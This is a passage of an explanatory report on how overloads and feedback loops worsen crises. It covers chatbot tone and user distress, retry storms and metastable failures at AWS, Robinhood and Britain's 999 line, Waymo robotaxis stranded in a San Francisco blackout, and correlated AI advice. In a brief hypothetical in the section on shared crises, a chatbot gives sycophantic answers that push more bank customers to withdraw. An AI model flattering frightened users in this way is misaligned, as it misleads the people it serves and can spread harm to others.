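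There is also some evidence that a chatbot's tone may influence the user's. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers told GPT-4 to imitate either an anxious or a calm person. The anxious version wrote more negative messages, and the tone of participants' messages was associated with the tone of the model's.

More recent tests found large differences between models. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another model scored the replies for expressions of frustration and despair. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with the largest Google Gemma model they tested contained strong negative emotion. Google's Gemini models also produced such language, but the rate for other companies' models was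 below 1%.

The difference seems to come from the later stages of training, which increased distressed language in Gemma but reduced it in two other families of models. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers cut Gemma's rate of strongly negative responses from 35% to 0.3%, so models that learn from human writing don't have to behave this way. However, the tests measured how models responded to rejection rather than to a user in distress, and companies have since replaced most of these models.

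### Evidence that chatbots relieve distress

Chatbots can also help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a generative AI chatbot. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is better evidence than most of the evidence of harm, because participants were assigned at random. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since any kind of attention may help. The trial also tested a therapy chatbot, which may behave differently from a general-purpose one.

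The benefits could be large because so many people use chatbots this way. In one survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 24% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for mental health. Many have little access to a therapist, and some may find it easier to confide in software than in a friend they worry about burdening.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced two studies carried out with the MIT Media Lab. Dohnány and colleagues report that these studies linked high use to more loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants. Lonely people may also use chatbots more in the first place. On the present evidence, a typical user probably gets some comfort or useful advice from a chatbot, but a small number of vulnerable users can come to serious harm.

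### In a shared crisis

The subjects in studies of chatbots and distress have so far been individual patients, volunteers making calm decisions, or simulated users. None of the studies described here measured whether chatbots amplify fear across a population during a shared crisis. Dohnány and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not known how common the loop was even in ordinary times.

Such amplification is plausible because private conversations can lead to public actions. Suppose a million customers of a troubled bank ask the same chatbot one morning whether to withdraw their money. If sycophantic answers raise the share who withdraw from 5% to 7%, 20,000 more people withdraw at about the same time, and news of the withdrawals frightens others. The loop gain would then depend on both the chatbot and the bank's other customers. A chatbot that explained deposit insurance clearly could just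 as easily reduce withdrawals.

A chatbot company could test this by preparing two versions of its model in advance, both with accurate emergency information, and instructing one to raise contrary evidence more readily. When a crisis came, it could randomly assign users to the two versions and compare how alarmed their later messages were. To find out whether the versions also affected what people did, it would need to survey users afterwards or work with a bank or a shop.

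## Overloads that feed on repeated requests

Like a chatbot that gives a bad answer, an app or telephone line that gives no answer can make things worse for a frightened person. Most people who get no answer try again, and every new attempt uses some of the capacity the service needs to recover.

### Why queues grow so suddenly

Suppose one operator answers a helpline. Calls arrive at an average rate of λ an hour, and the operator can handle μ an hour. The utilisation, λ/μ, is the share of time the operator is busy. In the simplest model, calls arrive independently at random moments, and their lengths vary so that a call in progress has, on average, as long left as a new one.

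Let T be the average time a caller spends waiting and talking. If λ callers arrive each hour and each stays for T hours, there are on average λT callers on the line at any moment. A new caller has to wait for all of them to finish, at 1/μ of an hour each, and then needs the same time for their own call:

T = (λT + 1)/μ

Solving for T gives

T = 1/(μ − λ).

If the average call takes a minute, μ is 60.

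| Utilisation | Calls per hour | Average time waiting and talking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 59.4 | 100 minutes |

For a single operator who can handle 60 calls an hour, going from 50% to 90% utilisation adds eight minutes to the average wait, and going from 90% to 99% adds another hour and a half. The operator can't use a quiet spell to answer calls that haven't come yet, so every busy spell leaves a backlog, and an operator who is nearly always busy has few gaps in which to clear it. If more than 60 calls an hour arrive, the queue keeps growing. A centre with many operators has shorter waits at the same utilisation, but they also rise steeply near capacity.

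### How retries multiply

The formula assumes that everyone waits without retrying. Suppose instead that a share f of attempts fails, and that everyone who fails tries again until they succeed. The retries then form a feedback loop with gain f, so 100 requests lead to 100/(1 − f) attempts in total. If 80% of attempts fail, 100 requests lead to 500 attempts.

The extra attempts also make failure more likely, so f rises with the load. *RetryGuard* (2025), a paper on retries in cloud computing, calculates that the retry rate increases very sharply once the load passes capacity.

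People and software both retry failed requests, and their retries multiply. A customer trying to check a balance in a banking app may press the button three times. For each press, the app may make four attempts before it shows an error, and the bank's server may query a database four times for each attempt. The database then receives 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 queries for one balance. The programmers at each layer probably chose a sensible number of attempts, because most failures are brief and another try usually works.

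### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a company's servers can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 600. If the company's app gets no answer within two seconds, it resends the request, up to twice. A fault cuts the servers' capacity to 500 a second, so unanswered requests pile up at 100 a second. After ten seconds, a new request has 1,000 others ahead of it and takes two seconds to get through, so the app starts to resend. Soon nearly every request times out and the app sends it three times, which raises the load to 1,800 a second.

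Engineers then fix the fault. The servers can process 1,000 requests a second again, but they are receiving 1,800, so the overload continues. Many of the requests they process have already timed out in the app, so hardly anybody gets an answer even though the servers are running at full capacity.

A five-second fault would have done no lasting harm. The backlog would have reached only 500 requests, and the servers would have cleared it in just over a second.

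Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, named this pattern a metastable failure, meaning an overload that keeps itself going after its trigger has gone. They call a service stable if it recovers by itself from any temporary overload, and vulnerable if it works normally but a big enough trigger could tip it into an overload that doesn't end. They add that these failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict, because past events give no sign of them. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering and health care already knew the problem well.

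Companies run vulnerable services on purpose because doing so is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the failure continues even when the cache is working again.

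They also prove that a service can't fail in this way if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. If retries are unlimited, no load is safe. With three attempts per request, the company in the earlier example would have to stay below 333 requests a second, a third of its capacity.

Huang and colleagues tested how narrow the margin can be by running a database on three servers, with a three-second timeout and up to four retries. They briefly cut the main server's processing power and watched whether the database recovered.

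| Cut in processing power | Duration | Successful requests per second before the cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the test that failed, attempts tripled to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%. An engineer who had tried only the 78% cut would have thought the database was safe. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for the dangerous conditions in advance with queueing formulas and simulations, which can cover far more combinations than tests on real machines.

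### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports. They counted 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter and at least four of the 15 major outages at AWS in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to deliberately refuse or drop requests, a practice called load shedding.

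The researchers found the cases partly by looking for retries and load shedding, so both are bound to be common in the sample. They also had to guess in some cases because the reports left out details. Companies publish reports mostly about serious outages, which fits the view in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) that metastability is a rare cause of failure but a surprisingly common one in widely reported cloud outages.

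A surge in load helped trigger only about 35% of cases, and some of those surges came from software. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs were involved in about 45%. So these failures usually start without a surge of requests from frightened people.

An overload can also sustain itself without retries. At Twitter, a test with heavy traffic lengthened a service's queue, which filled its memory. The software then spent more time clearing out old data, which slowed it down and lengthened the queue further. The success rate was still falling after engineers returned the load to its pre-test level. It stopped falling only after they cut the load further, and it stayed too low until they restarted the service.

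### A loop made entirely of software

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with a hidden defect in the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database (InfoQ, 2025). Programs that relied on DynamoDB could no longer find it. DynamoDB's errors began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted until 2:40 a.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

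But the trouble got worse for EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that a program called DropletWorkflow Manager looks after the physical servers behind EC2. It uses DynamoDB to give each server a lease that needs regular renewal. Thousands of leases expired during the database failure, according to Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage*. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to restore them all, but the backlog was so large that tasks timed out before it could finish them. The tasks then went back into the queue, according to the website Resiliency Architect, and the manager made no progress.

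The leases were not back in place until around 5:28 a.m., nearly three hours after the database had recovered, and only after engineers had limited the incoming work and restarted many of the machines. EC2 had problems for about 12 hours after the database recovered, but the retry loop caused only part of that delay. The rest came from a separate backlog of changes to network settings.

The overload could happen without anyone being afraid. AWS also controlled both the systems sending requests and the machines handling them, so its engineers could restart the machines and slow the requests, which they couldn't have done if the requests had come from a million worried customers.

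Suppose the same company, with room for 1,000 requests a second, normally receives only 300. Even if every request is sent three times, the load is 900, so the servers recover from any brief fault. In a scare, twice as many customers might open the app, and each might press the button twice. With every request still sent three times, the load could reach 300 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 3,600 a second, although the software is the same. A company that had correctly calculated its safety margin from the behaviour of calm customers would still be down all day.

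### Robinhood in March 2020

Robinhood is an American company whose app lets people trade shares without paying commission. On Monday 2 March 2020, with markets swinging violently over the coronavirus, the app stopped working just as trading opened. *Robinhood blames record trade volume & itself for outages* (2020) reports outages from 6:30 a.m. to 11 p.m. Pacific time that day and from 6:30 a.m. until just before 9 a.m. the next day. The first outage covered the whole trading session, in which the S&P 500 rose 4.6% (Los Angeles Times (2020)).

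Robinhood's founders explained that the infrastructure had "struggled with unprecedented load" and that this led to a "thundering herd" effect, which made its DNS fail (Robinhood (2020)). A thundering herd is a large number of programs or users making requests at the same moment, often because they were all waiting for the same thing. DNS, the domain name system, turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use, so when it fails, programs can't find each other even if they are all running.

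This sounds like a retry storm, a surge of repeated requests caused by the failure of earlier ones, but Robinhood didn't say how many of the requests were repeats. The stock market closed at 1 p.m. Pacific time, and the app stayed down for another ten hours, even though customers had much less reason to use it by then. The overload may have kept itself going, but it's also possible that engineers needed all evening to repair the DNS or kept the service off until they trusted it.

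Fear was only part of the reason for the load. Besides the volatile market, Robinhood also cited record trading volume and a record number of new accounts, and people who open an account during a slump may be hoping for a bargain. The company was also poorly prepared. In June 2021 FINRA, which regulates American brokers, found that Robinhood had failed to supervise its technology properly and had suffered a series of outages between 2018 and late 2020. Robinhood had a plan for keeping the business going in an emergency, but didn't use it in March 2020 because the plan covered only events at its physical premises.

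The outages hurt customers who couldn't trade. *Down $52,000 in a day* (Shen, 2020) reported on furious customers who wanted compensation, and FINRA found that individual customers had lost tens of thousands of dollars. It ordered Robinhood to pay more than $5 million to those affected. It also fined the company $57 million for the outages and other violations, such as giving customers false information about their balances. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges.

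### The British emergency line in June 2023

In Britain, anyone who dials 999 first reaches the telecoms company BT, whose staff ask which service the caller needs and transfer the call. On the morning of Sunday 25 June 2023, an error in a configuration file began to cut callers off. BT botched its first attempt to switch to a backup system, and from about 7:30 until 8:50 nobody could get through. The backup then worked, but slowly, until normal service returned at 16:56. The outage was the first nationwide loss of 999 since the service began in 1937.

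The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) says it is "widely assumed" that people who called repeatedly added to the delays for the rest of the day. The figures support this only weakly. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) counts nearly 14,000 unsuccessful attempts by 12,392 callers, so at most about 1,600 of the failed calls were repeats. The service would normally take some 96,000 calls that day.

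The count is rough, since the government's review puts the number of callers who couldn't get through at 9,641. The count also leaves out callers who got through and then rang again to ask where the ambulance was. But if redialling had multiplied calls as it does in the formula, there should be many more than 1.13 failed attempts per caller.

Slower service probably explains more of the delay. The backup system had fewer functions than the main one, so control-room staff had to ask callers where they were. On the one-operator helpline, with 48 calls an hour, callers spend an average of five minutes waiting and talking. If calls take 72 seconds instead of 60, the operator can handle only 50 an hour, and the average rises to 30 minutes. Staff had also been phoning back everyone whose call had dropped, which is another kind of retry. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call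 service outage* (2023) concluded that the backup's reduced capacity helped to prolong the incident.

Emergency services have no confirmed reports of serious harm. But the callers had unrelated emergencies on a Sunday morning, and many may not have known that anyone else was having trouble. An earthquake would bring far more first calls, and probably more redialling, so the British figures are a poor guide to how an emergency line would perform during one.

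Official advice was also slow. HM Coastguard told people at 9 a.m. to keep trying 999 and to use other numbers if that failed. The government's statement to the media came at about 15:45, little more than an hour before the disruption ended. Earlier advice might have reduced repeat calls, but some of it would have been wrong in areas the alternative numbers don't cover.

### Spacing out the retries

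The usual software remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program doubles its wait after each failure, say from one second to two, four and eight. Programmers should also randomize the delays. If 10,000 phones lose their connection together and all retry after exactly one second, their requests arrive at once. Random delays of up to 20 seconds would spread those requests out to about 500 per second.

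Backoff delays requests. If the waits start at one second and double each time, ten retries take 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. That may be fine for a software update but not for a call to the fire brigade. *RetryGuard* also finds that even a mild overload becomes expensive as retries accumulate.

Backoff, which makes clients wait longer between attempts, spreads out a brief spike in requests but doesn't reduce the load during a long overload. If 600 new requests arrive every second and each leads to three attempts, the servers eventually receive 1,800 attempts a second, however far apart the three attempts are. People also retry on their own schedule, and a worried customer who closes and reopens the app may reset its delay to one second.

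A retry budget deals with the lasting overload by limiting each program's extra requests to, say, 10% of its normal ones. After that, the program reports a failure. The load of 600 can then rise only to 660, well within the servers' capacity of 1,000. Budgets work especially well across several layers of software. Three layers that each make up to four attempts can turn one request into as many as 64, while three layers with 10% budgets can multiply the load by only 1.33. However, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another try. If a minor fault hits 20% of requests, a 10% budget leaves about half of the affected requests without a second attempt.

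### Refusing requests, and choosing which to answer

Once the overload has started, the servers usually need to receive less work. Instead of queuing every request, they can refuse some immediately. Suppose they receive 1,800 requests a second, and refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of answering it. They can then answer about 910 a second in time and refuse the other 890. Only 600 of the requests each second are new, so the servers are answering people faster than new customers arrive, and the retries die away.

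It's hard to know how many requests to refuse. Engineers who assume the trigger is the whole problem may cut the load to its normal level and find, as Twitter's engineers did, that the failure continues. Huang and colleagues note that this uncertainty leads to long repairs and drastic steps such as restarting servers. A rule based on queue length is safer than a guess, and Resiliency Architect lists one among the measures for preventing a repeat of the AWS collapse.

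A refusal can also alarm people. If a shop's website shows "try again in ten minutes", most customers probably won't worry, but if a bank's app shows the same message during a run, they may conclude that the bank has run out of money. The wording matters, and so does the delay, because telling everyone to wait ten minutes would bring them all back at once.

A service can also put urgent requests first. If 1,500 requests a second arrive at servers that can process 1,000, and 200 of them are urgent, the urgent ones can get answers almost as fast as when demand is low, while the other 1,300 compete for the remaining capacity of 800. Robinhood, for example, might have postponed new accounts and kept its capacity for customers who needed to sell. Companies that send remote help to stranded robotaxis have to make similar choices.

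Deciding which requests are urgent also takes capacity. BT's staff normally filter out about 30% of 999 calls as repeats, misdials or nuisance calls, but they have to answer each call first. An app could ask users whether their request is urgent, but in a scare most would say yes, many of them sincerely.

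## When every robotaxi asks for help at once

When a robotaxi's software can't determine whether it is safe to continue, it can send a question to a person in a remote office and wait for the answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis sent so many questions that the people answering them fell behind, and some cars stood in the road until somebody replied.

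### A precaution from the early days

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light with no power as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that the car can go. The assistant doesn't steer, but the car stays still until the assistant answers. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

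The check makes sense for one car at one junction, because a wrong guess could kill someone and the answer usually comes quickly. But when hundreds of cars with similar software met dark signals, their responses were correlated, as the market makers' were in the Flash Crash, and they all relied on the same group of assistants.

Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi rides. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions in January. Two weeks later the city filed its reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

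| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it to let other crews in. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
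| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and tries to park its cars or bring them back to its depots. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

Waymo hasn't explained why requests jumped at about 5 p.m. The sun had just set, so unlit junctions may have become harder for the software to interpret, and evening traffic may have added to the difficulty.

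Suspending the service stopped new trips, but the cars already out still had to reach a parking place or depot, probably through more dark junctions. This may be why the reports peaked after the suspension. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

### How many cars stopped, and who moved them

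Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the area without power. They had 1,593 stoppages, an average of just under two each. The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

Some accounts mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, as does a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, of a city hearing. That is nearly twice the number of Waymos that were in the area.

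Even the correct figure is a poor measure of how much the cars blocked the streets. Waymo points out that the figure includes cars held up by congestion or by other people's erratic driving, and some that may not have needed help. The company also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the figure counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one, and Waymo has kept the lengths and locations of the stops confidential, so the city can't work out how long its streets were blocked.

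Over 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. The accounts of the rest conflict:

- Waymo told KQED about 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and two cases in which first responders moved a car.
- SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, including at least two by first responders.
- SFMTA found at least four incidents in which first responders recorded moving a car, and thinks the true number was significantly higher because crews had more urgent things to do than paperwork.
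- A briefing for state legislators, the Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), reports that the cars ultimately finished their trips and returned to their depot, and doesn't mention any retrievals.

The last account can't be right for every car, since Waymo itself reports retrievals. The gap between two and four is harder to explain, but four is the safer minimum because Waymo listed only the cases it knew of, while the city's records come from the crews who did the work. Waymo's total also includes cars that had already parked out of the way, so not every retrieval cleared a blocked road.

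### An illustrative queue

Nobody outside the industry knows how often robotaxis ask for help. Seven companies refused to tell US Senator Markey (2026) how often their remote staff step in, so the request rates and handling times below are invented. The staffing figures come from KQED, which reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

Suppose all 70 operators are on duty, each request takes an operator one minute, and each car makes one request per hour of driving. The operators can handle 4,200 requests an hour and receive about 3,000. With that many operators, someone is nearly always free, so each request delays a car by only that minute.

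Then a blackout hits 800 of the cars, and they start to make more requests.

| Requests per hour of driving, from each car in the blackout | Total requests if no car had to wait, as a share of capacity | How long each request holds a car up | Cars in the blackout standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 1 minute | 13 |
| 2 | 90% | Just over 1 minute | 27 |
| 3 | 110% | 3 minutes | 100 |
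| 6 | 167% | 11 minutes | 410 |

Increasing requests from one an hour to two adds a couple of seconds to each stop, but increasing them from two to three adds nearly two minutes. At six requests an hour, about half the cars are standing still.

Unlike the queue on the telephone helpline, this one levels off when demand exceeds capacity, because a car that is waiting can't run into another problem. If each stop lasts t hours, a car in the blackout that makes three requests per hour of driving sends one every 1/3 + t hours, and each of the other 2,200 cars sends one every 1 + t hours. The queue stops growing when the requests match what the operators can handle:

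800/(1/3 + t) + 2,200/(1 + t) = 4,200

This gives a t of about 0.048 hours, or three minutes. Cars in Phoenix would also wait three minutes unless the operators put San Francisco's requests first or last.

The example also shows why smaller power cuts gave no warning. If a blackout affected only 80 cars and each made ten requests an hour, the total would be 3,720 an hour, or 89% of capacity, and delays would last a couple of seconds.

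Extra staff would help if they arrived in time. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city hearing in March 2026 that the company can increase the supply of remote assistance to match demand. In the example, keeping up with six requests an hour would take 117 operators, so Waymo would have to add 47 before the streets filled up.

The stopped cars could also cause more requests. Waymo accepts that cars waiting for confirmation contributed to congestion, and it lists congestion among the possible causes of the stoppages. Together, these effects would form a feedback loop, though nobody has measured its strength. If congestion pushed requests from three an hour to six, the number of stopped cars would quadruple. This would be a metastable failure only if it continued after the power returned.

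### Dispatchers on hold

San Francisco's 911 operators received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Most had nothing to do with robotaxis. The fire department received 801 calls over 24 hours instead of the usual 507. Power cuts normally add to its work because people get stuck in lifts and alarms go off.

The stopped Waymos added to this work. When one is in the way, a firefighter first tries to direct it with hand signals, then talks to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so the firefighter can drive the car away.

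Dispatchers can also call Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m. they called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. That made it harder for the city to clear the cars that the surge had left in the road.

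A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance that dispatchers had sent out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city told robotaxi companies to keep their cars away from a fire in Chinatown, but a Waymo blocked one of the fire crews on Grant Avenue as it headed there. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

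The calls to Waymo were a small part of the dispatchers' extra work. They took two hours and 36 minutes over a five-hour period, or about half of one person's time. If a typical 911 call takes two minutes, the 1,193 extra calls that day took about 40 hours. The more serious harm came from where the delays occurred, because someone can die if one ambulance is 40 minutes late, even if the city's other ambulances are on time.

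The public also had to report the cars. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The city's count excludes any repeat calls about the same stationary car, though someone still had to answer them.

The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. In December the mayor had to contact the company's chief executive.

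### The outage or the robotaxis?

SFMTA says it is difficult to separate the effects of the outage from the extra disruption that stranded robotaxis caused. The city keeps its records to run emergency services, not to evaluate Waymo.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. For the city as a whole, this is probably right. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the emergency department advised residents to stay at home. Human drivers, who far outnumbered the robotaxis, also get confused at dark junctions. But the robotaxis may still have contributed substantially to the gridlock on the streets where they stopped.

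If researchers had the time, place and length of every stoppage, they could get closer to an answer by comparing bus delays at dark junctions where a Waymo stopped with delays at similar junctions where none did. The comparison might exaggerate the harm, because the cars probably stopped most often where traffic was already worst. Waymo reports these details to the CPUC but claims they are confidential, and the city has asked the commission to reject that claim.

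SFMTA argues that preparing for a larger fleet or an earthquake matters more than working out the exact blame. It wants each company to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size and test it with the city. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that needed addressing in that proceeding.

### New software and new rules

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It could also mark part of a city as blacked out so that cars there would request fewer confirmations. In the example, cutting requests from six an hour to three reduces the number of stopped cars from 410 to 100. But cars that send fewer requests have to get through more dark junctions without human confirmation. The risk depends on how often remote assistants had been telling cars to wait, which Waymo does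 not seem to have published.

At the March hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said the company had improved its ability to staff major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software.

In April the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, announced the state's own rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can now close an area to robotaxis, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. The department can limit the size of a fleet or where it drives, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. Companies must also report how long each immobilised car blocked a lane and whether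 several stopped at once. Much of this information was missing after the blackout.

The hotline rule, which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a person who knows the car's situation to pick up within 30 seconds. This would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold in December, but it doesn't limit how long a car can stay in the way. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a car at all. A company could also meet the deadline by moving staff to the hotline from answering the cars' requests for help, leaving more cars stuck.

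An early version of California's SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that this ignored how often cars ask for help. The objection is a good one. A fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 workers, who in the example would be busy 5% of the time on an ordinary day. A later version, described by CalMatters, instead required enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, which is closer to what went wrong in December.

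The bill has since become law. According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), it allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires better operator support from 2028. The fine would probably have applied to the 40-minute ambulance delay, but it would not apply to a car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, even though a fire can spread far in that time.

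Federal regulators have so far relied on warnings. In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (law firm Holland & Knight, 2026). Later that month Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area congressman, proposed national standards (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's DMV went further in November, banning Waymo from the state's freeways because the company's cars kept driving into construction zones. That problem was unrelated to the blackout.

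### Fireworks and floods

Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026, three days after the hotline rule took effect. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars trapped near the Presidio, a large park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. A traffic jam keeps a car out until its battery is flat, and the dead car then makes the jam worse, a loop that didn't depend on remote assistants.

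Heavy rain on 18 November was a better test of whether Waymo had learned to act early. The company had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but it didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m. Several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The following week, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m., before more storms arrived, and the mayor thanked the company (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

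Stopping early keeps the cars out of the way, but it also leaves people without a ride in bad weather. It works only when there is a forecast, and substation fires and earthquakes come without one. The new software doesn't seem to have been through a power cut as large as December's yet.

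## When many people rely on the same models and agents

San Francisco's robotaxis stopped together because they had similar software and met the same dark traffic lights. Millions of savers could likewise react the same way at once if they take advice from the same few AI models, or let AI agents (programs that plan and carry out actions by themselves) move their money. Most of the evidence about this comes from simulations, because few agents have that much authority yet.

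### A better model that makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on very similar ones. It is usually compared to farming, where one disease can wipe out a field of identical crops. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to prove that monoculture can also do harm without such a shock.

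Suppose two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, only one of whom is good, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. A firm's own evaluator ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and third 15%.

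| A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant | If the other firm uses its own evaluator | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Using its own evaluator | 44% | 42.3% |
| Using the algorithm | 47.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both use it, and each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good applicant. If both had used their own evaluators, each would have had a 44% chance. When the first firm overlooks the good applicant, a second firm with its own evaluator might still spot her, but one using the same algorithm takes the next name on the same list.

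The loss in this example is small. More generally, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. In a crisis, though, the bigger problem is that everyone makes the same mistake at the same time.

### Why large numbers stop helping

Suppose N investors each estimate what a share is worth. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

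σ²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

As N grows, 1/N shrinks to nothing and the variance approaches ρσ². More investors can't reduce it below that.

| Number of investors | Typical error of the average, if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 32% | 71% |

A very large group therefore varies as much as 1/ρ independent people would. At a correlation of 0.5, a million investors are worth two.

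Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates that the advice given to any two clients of AI financial advisers would have a correlation of about 0.49. One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, so two random users have the same provider about 66% of the time. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in advice comes from each client's own circumstances, and that models from different companies share 48% of the rest. The correlation is therefore 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66). At that level, a large population of clients would behave like about 2 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over very many companies would raise that number only to about 3.5, because different companies' models resemble each other.

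The 40% is a guess, and fear could change all of these numbers. Correlation isn't always harmful, because if a bank really is insolvent, a million agents that all detect it are correct.

### How much money agents move

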